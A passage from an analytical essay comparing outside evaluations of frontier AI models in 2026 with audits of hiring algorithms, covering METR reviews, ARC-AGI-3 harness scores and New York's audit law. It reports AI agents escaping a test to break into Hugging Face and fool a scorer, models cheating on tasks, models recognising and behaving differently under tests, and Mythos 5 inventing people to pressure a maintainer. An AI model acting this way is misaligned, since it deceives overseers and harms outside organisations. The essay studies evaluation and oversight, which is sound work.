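Apollo advised against releasing an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Saying that it advised against releasing Claude Opus 4 itself makes Anthropic look worse than the evidence justifies. But readers also can't know whether Apollo would have been happy with the final model without Apollo's results on the version that Anthropic released.

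HireVue's press release had mentioned none of the problems ORCAA found. Anthropic disclosed a much more damaging judgment, although it could have argued that the snapshot was no longer relevant. Explaining the advice in its own document gave Anthropic an advantage, but a small one compared with leaving the advice out.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 concluded that the risk of a catastrophe resulting from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". METR agreed. Anthropic could have quoted that agreement accurately and still left readers with too rosy a picture, for several reasons:

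- METR was "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. The model might recognise a test and behave better during it.
- METR thought Anthropic had very little evidence to set an upper limit on what the model could do by itself.
- METR would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A review before release would not have had that evidence.

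METR also found that Anthropic had summarized its own evidence too favourably. To argue that Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them believed the model could do so within three months, even with better tools. But according to Anthropic's system card, three of them had originally thought it was likely and two had thought it was already possible. All five changed their minds after Anthropic followed up with them. METR wrote that Anthropic's phrasing "somewhat overstates the results" and that the follow-up might have pressured those employees.

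This is fairly close to what HireVue did, because the figure was correct but Anthropic left out something readers needed to interpret it. The main difference is that Anthropic had published the fuller account elsewhere, so METR could point to it and anyone can check it.

METR's criticisms also changed because Anthropic revised its report in response to them. METR sent its draft review on 25 February 2026, received a new version of the report on 3 March, and then dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones. In METR's earlier review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, significant criticisms fell from six to three and minor ones from 17 to nine, though a few of the final criticisms were new.

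One would hope for this from a review, but people who read only the last version see fewer problems and may conclude that the developer's first attempt was better than it was. For Opus 4.6, METR solved this by publishing both reviews, listing the differences and recommending the first. Landers, HireVue's second auditor, had also revised his draft after hearing from the company, but HireVue published only the final text.

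METR dropped or softened some criticisms because of information that Anthropic gave it privately, and readers have to trust METR about these. In one case, Anthropic told METR about methodological problems in a test of how well Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and said the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but more inclined to suspect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

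METR also checked the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report. Anthropic had labelled four of them as intellectual property, but METR thought one of those four was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. METR also thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of the five passages. It otherwise supported the redactions.

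Two months later, METR went further and publicly rejected a developer's central argument, which neither of HireVue's auditors had done. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 general risk report that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) responded that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". One objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before fully automating it. METR did not show that the risk was high.

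### Two reports on the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood published a 91-page report.

| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
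|---|---|---|
| Period | From before the attack to the days after it | Mostly 7 to 13 July; OpenAI had set the limits at 26 June to 13 July |
| Main subject | What happened, why safeguards failed and what OpenAI would change | How the agents reasoned and worked together |
| OpenAI's own response | Covered | Outside the scope |
| Evidence | OpenAI's internal records | About 1,300 transcripts and a set of the agents' messages, all supplied by OpenAI |

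The scope left OpenAI itself to report what its staff knew and when, the questions most embarrassing for its management. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledged that one of the company's teams had noticed some of the agents' unauthorized activity in late May, but that the leaders who responded to a related security incident in July were not aware of the significance of that activity. Axios put the missed warning in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) also reported that OpenAI learned of the breach only a week after it happened.

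So OpenAI did not use the narrow scope to hide these failures, at least. But the METR report did not provide outside confirmation of OpenAI's account of them. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was not part of METR's job.

OpenAI and METR described the agents' motive differently. OpenAI wrote that a primary driver was the agents' attempts to cheat by looking up solutions online. METR found that most agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it, and that stealing the answers was not the main aim. OpenAI wrote much the same further down its post, explaining that most agents already had an answer but thought the scorer would reject it. The two accounts differ mostly in emphasis, but someone who read only OpenAI's first explanation would get a simpler and slightly wrong story.

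OpenAI introduced the METR report as an "independent investigation" of "model alignment issues" and linked to the full text. It did not claim that METR had reviewed the whole incident, so it described the scope more accurately than HireVue had. OpenAI did not mention in that introductory sentence that it had set the dates and could redact the report. METR disclosed both facts near the beginning of the report, along with its use of about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models.

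Readers can check only some of METR's claims against its quotations from the agents. METR's private report included over 100 extracts of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets so that readers wouldn't mistake them for the agents' own words, a kind of mistake that HireVue's square brackets had made more likely.

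OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood back twice after they noted gaps in the data, and gave them a larger set of transcripts. They spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. If OpenAI had only wanted a favourable quotation, it could have stopped after the first visit.

### What did GPT-6 Astra score?

ARC-AGI-3 is a test of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals an AI model must work out for itself. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published results for OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. The foundation had tested it with two different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games.

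| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| What the model carries forward | Notes that it chooses to keep | Its hidden reasoning, and a condensed record of long conversations |
| Who designed these features | ARC Prize, in the same form for every developer | OpenAI |
| Astra's best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of that run | About $26,000 | About $19,000 |

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize calls the standard harness its "apples-to-apples comparison" between developers. The adapter instead measures how well a model does with the tools its developer built for it. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", giving the score as 99.9% without naming the harness in that passage.

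OpenAI had a reasonable argument for the higher figure. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved all six levels of one game when it could keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. If people normally use a model with these features, a test without them will underestimate what it can do. ARC Prize evidently saw some merit in this argument, because it now reports both results. But OpenAI could have made the argument and still told readers in the same sentence which result it was citing.

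The launch page also quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who said that Astra had surpassed "our human action-efficiency baseline on 96% of levels", meaning that it usually needed fewer moves than a typical person. Astra achieved this with the Provider Adapter harness, which the quotation on OpenAI's page does not mention. ARC Prize also left the harness out of the summary of its own post and specified it only further down, so OpenAI did not have to cut anything. ORCAA had made the same mistake when it wrote its main finding about HireVue without naming the product.

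OpenAI altered Kamradt's words on the Japanese version of the page. "Our" human baseline became one that OpenAI set, and the best model "we've ever tested" became the best that OpenAI has tested. This is almost certainly a translation error, since it makes the praise look less independent, but it gave Japanese readers a false idea of whose standard Astra had met.

Journalists then made the comparison worse. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%. That is about eight times Sol's score, but the mismatched figures made it look almost 13 times as high.

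Readers could easily find the missing condition. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) gave both results in its headline on launch day, and the programmer Simon Willison noted both on his blog. Engler, by contrast, had been unable to quote the line from ORCAA that contradicted HireVue.

### One evaluation, several headlines

A summary can mislead even if it quotes the evaluator correctly. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

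The numbers are so far apart because of the longest tasks. If cheating counts as success, Sol presumably does well on most of them, and the 50% point is far beyond the longest tasks METR can test. If METR discards the cheating, it has no data for several informative long tasks, and many different curves fit the remaining data. The confidence interval for the 71-hour figure therefore reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

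Someone could base at least four headlines on this evaluation:

- **Sol manages 11-hour tasks.** This follows METR's usual method. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that it would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from a competitor.
- **Sol manages tasks of more than 270 hours.** This is nearly seven working weeks, and it treats breaking the rules as doing the job.
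- **Sol cheats more than any other public model METR has tested with the same software.** This is accurate, but METR warned that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.
- **Sol is not capable enough to fully automate AI research.** METR did conclude this, but mostly from other evidence.

OpenAI could have quoted either of the first two figures, using the larger to impress customers or the smaller to reassure people who worry about dangerous capabilities. Either would have been a real figure from METR's post, but quoting it alone would have left out METR's statement that it considered none of the figures robust.

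The press mostly avoided this trap. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) put the uncertainty in its headline, and so did Transformer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* led with the cheating. Its full headline said Sol cheated more "than any model before it", but METR had compared Sol only with public models it had evaluated in one particular setup.

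How METR scored cheating had mattered much less a few months earlier, when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It found 14 runs with real cheating, and counting them as successes would have raised the time horizon by roughly 40%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 3 hours 50 minutes. For Sol, the same choice changed the result by a factor of at least 24. A summary giving only METR's main figure was therefore adequate for Codex-Max but would have been misleading for Sol.

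### Does HireVue's partial quotation recur?

None of the four cases clearly shows a developer rewriting an evaluator's sentence to broaden its meaning. OpenAI came closest when it used the 99.9% figure without mentioning the harness, which made a result obtained under a special condition look like the ordinary one. However, the quotation ARC Prize had given OpenAI already lacked that condition. HireVue went further by altering ORCAA's sentence and contradicting ORCAA's warning about the use case.

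These cases can't show how common the practice is, because they are well known and three of them involve evaluators that published their own detailed accounts. A developer that expects readers to compare its summary with the evaluator's report has good reason to be careful. Selective quotation is more likely when the evaluator publishes nothing, and in those cases outsiders can't detect it. Someone could compare each of the 12 partnership reports that METR lists with the developer's own account, but no such comparison is possible for tests that appear only in a system card.

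O'Neil said she could not comment on the HireVue audit, but METR is better placed to object if a developer misquotes it. Under its agreements on Codex-Max and Sol, METR could freely publish anything that depended only on public information. That should cover a correction, since the developer's claim and METR's report would be public.

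## Where does evaluating a frontier model differ from auditing a hiring tool?

In most respects, evaluators of frontier models depend on the developer at least as much as auditors of hiring software depended on the vendor. But anyone with access can retest a model after release, and some governments now have their own staff who can test models.

### Who writes the standard?

pymetrics chose the four-fifths rule as its measure of fairness, but it didn't write the rule, and anyone with the pass rates could do the division. Developers of frontier models largely write their own risk thresholds. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic placed the model at a level it calls CB-1, which concerns help with making known chemical or biological weapons. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, which concerns novel ones. For AI research, the company looked for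 a sustained doubling in its pace of development that it could attribute to AI.

The last of these is much harder to check than an impact ratio, because someone has to estimate how fast the company would have moved without AI. METR spent part of the autumn inside Anthropic studying this question. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but that finding doesn't establish whether AI caused the increase. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say by how much.

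An outsider can still hold a developer to a threshold that the developer wrote. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The Northeastern auditors never had to argue with pymetrics about whether its tool had reached 0.8.

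Evaluators don't always check the thresholds. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before release, without pay and with 10 business days of access, and asked whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research. METR said the work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic wrote in the system card's summary that external testing "produced findings consistent with" its own determination about AI research. Both statements can be true, but a reader of Anthropic's summary could easily think that an outsider had confirmed the threshold was not crossed.

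Evaluators are more dependent on developers when developers write their own thresholds, because the company sets the pass mark and can later change it. Developers have some excuse for doing this, since no regulator had an equivalent of the four-fifths rule for novel weapons or runaway AI research, and publishing a threshold is better than having none.

### Can anyone count what happened afterwards?

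Hiring software makes thousands of decisions that researchers can count, which is how the 2026 applicant data revealed disparities that the pymetrics audit had not tested for. A catastrophe caused by AI would leave no such record before it happened, so an evaluator has to infer the risk from milder misbehaviour, the model's capabilities and the developer's safeguards.

Even the milder misbehaviour can be too rare for a short test to catch. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the security company's account of how its tests led AI models to attack real systems, puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. At exactly one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once or more (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). With 3,000 runs, the chance of missing it would be about 74%. Before a release, Irregular typically runs at least thousands of simulations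 across several models, and has 48 to 72 hours to finish.

Incidents short of a catastrophe leave records, which are the closest thing frontier AI has to back-testing. After Claude models broke into outside organisations in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe. pymetrics' pre-release tests had fallen short in a similar way. But the records that revealed the break-ins belonged to Anthropic, just as the hiring records belonged to pymetrics, so an outsider needs the developer's cooperation even to find out that an earlier reassurance was wrong.

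### Retesting after release

HireVue sold its scoring system to employers, so a sceptic could not simply sign up and test it on invented candidates. Many frontier models are on sale to the public. If a developer exaggerates such a model's abilities or safety, anyone with access can repeat the test, and METR has published reports on openly released models without an invitation. Evaluators of these models therefore depend noticeably less on the developer.

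Public access helps much less with testing the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic has restricted Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners because of its skill at hacking (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Models on general release come with safeguards that block some requests. If a public model refuses to help with a cyberattack, a tester learns that the safeguard worked that time, but learns little about what someone who got around it could do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives this as the reason for testing without safeguards. Only the developer can supply a version of a closed model without them.

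Some models are meant only for a developer's internal use, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that these may escape outside evaluation if a planned public release is what triggers it. Such a model could be doing the company's own AI research. METR tested internal models in early 2026, but only at four companies that had agreed to it.

### Models that recognize a test

The Northeastern auditors kept their plans vague so that pymetrics could not prepare for them. They did not need to hide anything from the model, because it was a fixed formula that gave the same numbers from the games the same score, whether they came from an applicant or an auditor.

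A frontier model can detect from a test's wording that it is being tested, for instance because a request is too carefully planned to come from an ordinary user. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the test will make it look safer than it is with real users. The model may also behave worse, because it assumes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

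Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that, during one experimental training run, the rate at which a model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that when the two organisations trained models not to scheme, the models' covert behaviour decreased but they also became more aware of their situation, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from recognising the tests.

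Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They showed each model 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the interaction seemed to have emerged naturally. A transcript's score was the share of answers pointing to a test. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen test transcript would score higher than a randomly chosen one from real use, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. Results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest closed model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

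These results show how well models can recognize a test when asked, but not how often they suspect one unprompted. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out, without being asked, that it was taking a test of web research, and then decrypted the answers.

The newest figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examine transcripts of its behavioural tests, and a judge model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on LessWrong, gives the share of transcripts that scored this high:

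| Model | Share of transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These are much higher than the roughly 9% that *The Evaluation Differential* cites for Claude Opus 4.7 from another test, but that figure counted only transcripts in which the model stated its suspicion. cheema credits Anthropic with measuring the problem but complains that it says little about whether the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. That is a fair complaint, because readers need the size of the effect to know how far to discount a good result.

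Researchers disagree about how much recognizing a test usually changes a model's behavior, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes evidence on both sides. In one experiment, adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. In another, on reasoning models that anyone can download, the same kind of edit had at most a small effect on their answers. But a model can also recognize a test without mentioning it, and editing its remarks wouldn't show how that affects its behavior.

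*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation. No auditor of a hiring algorithm would have to refuse for that reason.

Evaluators can do something about test recognition without access to a model's internals. The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models acting as research assistants will sabotage safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), it measured how often the models recognised the test, both unprompted and when asked. The AI system running the test could also rewind a conversation and try again if the tested model showed signs of recognising it. But the methods for detecting unstated recognition, or for suppressing recognition to see whether behaviour changes, work on the model's internal activity.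 For a closed model, only the developer can provide that access. Test recognition therefore makes evaluators more dependent on developers, and this dependence will probably grow if newer models keep getting better at recognising tests.

### Tests that reached real companies

An audit of hiring software can leak applicants' personal data, but it is unlikely to harm outsiders much in other ways. Pymetrics' auditors worked on a virtual computer with the company's records, and none of their experiments changed anyone's application. In 2026, by contrast, AI models taking cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests.

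OpenAI was the first to disclose such a case, the attack on Hugging Face, in July. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems. Irregular had provided the test environments. The models were told to find hidden information on a fictional network and that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

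In the scenario behind the most serious of these break-ins, a fictional company shared its name with a real website. Irregular said it normally checks for such overlaps but missed this one because the site was not widely known. Models from several of its customers had targeted the site. Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing (*Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, Claims Journal, 2026). *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) also linked Irregular's tests to incidents with OpenAI's models.

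Irregular declined to tell Martin whether any other clients had been affected. It later wrote that it had waited for all the relevant customers to comment first, "out of respect for their respective processes", and had made sure that the victims were notified. Because Irregular waited, the public learned of a flaw in an evaluator's work from the companies it evaluates, at a time those companies chose, though waiting may have been a normal courtesy between a contractor and its clients.

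Anthropic also revised its own account in September, when it disclosed a fourth break-in, dating from January. It had found the break-in while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Its first search had missed those transcripts. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. The outside review was therefore useful before it began, much as ORCAA's questions led HireVue to discover the ethnic gap in who got a human reviewer.

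In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. By September, it thought the models had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic publicly corrected its earlier account, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said, a mistake that an auditor of a scoring formula could not make.

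Anthropic and Irregular first investigated their own failures. Anthropic then signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, which gives METR access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. The developer again chose the investigator, though the terms seem generous.

Outside critics were harsher about the original error. In *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, Gallagher, Manson and Robertson quote a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who said many security professionals would see it as "sloppy". He thought an ordinary security company might face lawsuits for similar mistakes.

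Not every incident came from a misconfiguration or from Irregular. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test in July, and that the model took unauthorized actions online. Kumari reports that the model tried and failed to get malicious code into a real software project, and that it invented people to pressure the project's maintainer.

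These incidents give developers a good reason to be strict about who tests their models and how. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. But a developer could also use such requirements to turn away an evaluator it finds inconvenient, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had done so. pymetrics could not have rejected a critical auditor on the grounds that the audit might accidentally hack a third party.

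### Findings that are too dangerous to publish

Pymetrics' auditors removed one section of their report to protect trade secrets, but with frontier models secrecy may also protect the public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions and describe the important ones. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could serve as a roadmap for speeding up AI development. He may be right, but both reasons favour secrecy, so readers can't tell how much each one mattered. Developers don't always redact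 evaluators' work. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), but made no redactions. Publishing the evidence was the best safeguard in the pymetrics audit, but it is a weaker remedy when some of the evidence could do harm.

### Governments with their own testers

In 2020, no government body tested hiring tools the way government institutes now test frontier models. The EEOC could enforce the law against employers, but the public had to rely on auditors such as ORCAA and the Northeastern team to examine the products. The UK AI Security Institute has technical staff who design their own tests, two of whom helped write *EvalDetectBench*. The institute needs developers' consent to test an unreleased model, but it doesn't need their fees.

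Its test of Mythos 5 also led two organisations to examine the same event, which did not happen in the hiring audits. In October 2026, the institute and Anthropic both published analyses of the attack on the software project. According to Kumari, the institute found that Mythos 5 often continued even after being told that its target was a real person unconnected to the test. Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript and found that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, against 0% to 13% for three other models. This is a little like the back-checks in Gujarat, except that both organisations had a stake in the incident.

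Governments also have powers that private evaluators lack. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models over national security concerns, and the company had to suspend access until the government lifted the controls. A developer has more reason to cooperate with a government tester if refusing might lead to measures like that. The institutes therefore reduce evaluators' dependence on developers, though only in the countries that have them and for the risks they choose to study.

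### Likenesses and differences

The last column compares an evaluator's dependence on an AI developer with an auditor's dependence on a hiring vendor.

| | Hiring tools in 2020 | Frontier models in 2026 | Dependence on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the evaluator | The vendor | Mostly the developer, before release | Similar |
| Private information | The vendor supplies it | The developer supplies it | Similar |
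| Who summarizes the result | The vendor in its publicity, sometimes also the auditor | The developer in its system card, sometimes also the evaluator | Similar |
| Standard | A regulator's rule of thumb for bias | Thresholds largely written by developers | Worse |
| Later outcomes | Thousands of decisions to count | Lesser incidents, but no record of a catastrophe before it happens | Worse |
| Retesting the released product | Needs the vendor or a client | Open to anyone with access | Milder |
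| Testing before release or without safeguards | Unreleased models need the vendor's consent | Both need the developer's consent if the model is closed | Similar before release, worse for safeguards |
| Recognizing a test | Impossible for a fixed classifier | Common, and better in newer models | Worse |
| Harm to outsiders from testing | Mainly a risk to privacy | Break-ins at real organisations | Worse |
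| Reasons to withhold evidence | Trade secrets and personal data | Also the danger of helping others build risky systems | Worse |
| Government testers | None comparable | Institutes with technical staff | Milder |

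## What rules and contracts could make evaluators less dependent on developers?

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). The requirement took effect in July 2023, so there is now a record to learn from. The city stopped vendors from choosing the audit's main question. But it left companies to choose and pay their auditors, and it hardly checked what the companies published.

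### Whom does New York count as independent?

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". An employer may not screen candidates with an automated tool unless the tool has had such an audit within the past year. The details are in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which disqualifies an auditor who:

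- has ever been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool
- has an employment relationship with the employer or the vendor at any point during the audit
- has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either company during the audit

These exclusions stop a vendor from auditing itself or hiring one of its shareholders, but the vendor can still pick the auditor, pay the fee and hint at more work. The fee presumably doesn't count as a financial interest in the company, since otherwise no paid auditor could qualify. Two of the three exclusions apply only while the audit lasts, so an auditor could take a job with the vendor the day after finishing.

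ORCAA, Landers and the Northeastern team would probably all have qualified as auditors under the rule in 2020. The rule might have disqualified Landers later, because someone who has helped develop a tool can never audit it, and HireVue's fellowship was supposed to help improve its games.

The law makes employers responsible for audits, but vendors have the data and the code, so a vendor often arranges the audit. In one of the rule's examples, an employer asks its vendor for an audit, and the vendor sends an auditor data from several employers. HireVue (2023) hired DCI Consulting Group in January 2023, before the rule was final. HireVue argued that vendors should share responsibility for audits and that the criteria should be standardized.

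HireVue's position is sensible because one thorough audit of a widely used tool costs less than dozens of separate ones, and an employer's own auditor usually can't see how the vendor trained its models. But it also means the seller again arranges the audit of its own product.

### A fixed question, loosely answered

The law improves most clearly on the 2020 pymetrics audit by requiring basic calculations that no one can agree to omit. Every audit must cover sex, race and ethnicity. It must also cover combinations of these categories, which pymetrics' auditors had agreed to leave out. The employer must publish each group's size, pass rate and impact ratio, and the number of people the audit left out because their sex or race was unknown.

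Companies do publish unflattering numbers under this rule. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits that appeared between July 2023 and early November 2024, and 53% of them contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. HireVue's readers in 2020 saw no ratios from ORCAA. The earlier *Null Compliance* study found that nearly all audits reported ratios above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios, and one low ratio is enough to place it in the 53%.

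The law sets no pass mark, which probably makes honest reporting easier. An employer with a ratio of 0.7 has complied as fully as one with a ratio of 1, although it may be liable under other laws.

The rule is much looser about whose data the audit uses. An employer can rely on an audit that pools many employers' applicants if it contributed any data of its own, however little, or has never used the tool. Suppose an employer passes 60% of its 500 white applicants and 30% of its 500 Black applicants, so the ratio of the pass rates is 0.5. The vendor adds them to 99,000 applicants from elsewhere, split evenly between the two groups, with half of each group passing. The pooled ratio is 0.99, and the employer can post that on its website. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in the audit it had posted.

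If there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use "test data" instead. In some audits this meant scores from a random number generator, which reveal nothing about the tool because every group has the same chance of a high score. In others, every group had exactly the same pass rate. Only 16% of the audit reports used test data, but this seems to be about the weakest test that could still count as an audit.

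Missing information matters more, because 83% of audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose an audit includes 100 Black applicants, of whom 50 passed, and another 25 people whose race is unknown. If all 25 were Black, the true pass rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 40% (50 of 125) to 60% (75 of 125). When Gerchick and colleagues made this extreme assumption for each group in turn, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, 28% could have been. The researchers don't claim that the extreme case is likely, but even under the milder assumption, many gaps between groups could have gone undetected.

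For tools that give scores, an audit compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. Many employers interview far fewer than half of their applicants, and a gap that satisfies the four-fifths rule at the median can violate it at a stricter cut-off. An employer that interviews only the top tenth could therefore truthfully publish a passing ratio at the median even if its own cut-off violates the rule. HireVue's lenient cut-off in 2020 raised the same problem.

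According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also leave auditors, or whoever sets their standards, to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors can also exclude some historical data if they disclose this. Any audit needs some professional judgement, but that judgement is less trustworthy when the company has chosen the auditor.

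### Harver and HireVue under the law

Harver, which owns pymetrics, published BABL AI's audit report of 17 July 2025 with its own introduction at the front, pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*. Harver had run the bias tests itself, on applicants from 2024. BABL AI inspected documents and data samples, interviewed staff and observed some of the calculations. It passed the company on all three parts of the audit: disparate impact, governance and risk assessment.

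Financial auditors work in much the same way, checking accounts that the company has prepared itself. Such checking is still less than the Northeastern team did in 2020, when it designed and ran its own tests.

The audit's impact ratios look good, at 0.99 for women and at least 0.91 for every racial group large enough for the calculation. Black applicants had the highest pass rate of those groups, at 59%, but the lowest pooled rate in the data from 2018 to 2022. The tool may have become fairer, or the applicants and jobs may have changed. The audit can't show whether the gaps at individual positions have disappeared, because it combines all the models and uses only the 50th percentile as a cut-off.

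BABL AI wrote that its fee did not depend on its verdict. Northeastern's fee did not depend on its verdict either. BABL AI also wrote that it had not certified the model as "bias-free". That statement comes a few pages after Harver's assurance that its tools are "fair and unbiased", so this time anyone who reads the whole document can at least see the auditor's correction.

Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in audits posted by different employers, and concluded that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had probably all used the same pooled analyses of HireVue's tools. Every duplicate they found was in an audit by DCI, and all but one concerned HireVue. They couldn't establish the cause in every case. Pooling is legal, so the duplicates aren't evidence of wrongdoing by DCI. But a JetBlue applicant who finds the audit on the airline's website can't learn from it how JetBlue's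 own use of the tool affects the people who apply.

Yearly audits also give auditors a recurring income to protect. The researchers found 2024 successors for 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023, and almost all were by the same auditor as the year before. This doesn't show that the auditors were lenient, since keeping an auditor who knows the system has advantages. One auditor in the sample gave verdicts of "passed", and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool in any respect. It may have been lenient, but a company whose tool fails can also fix the problem before publishing the audit, or not publish it at all.

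### Why most employers published nothing

In the *Null Compliance* study, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits, about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. Later searches found more audits, but Gerchick and colleagues found them for only about 2% of the Fortune 500.

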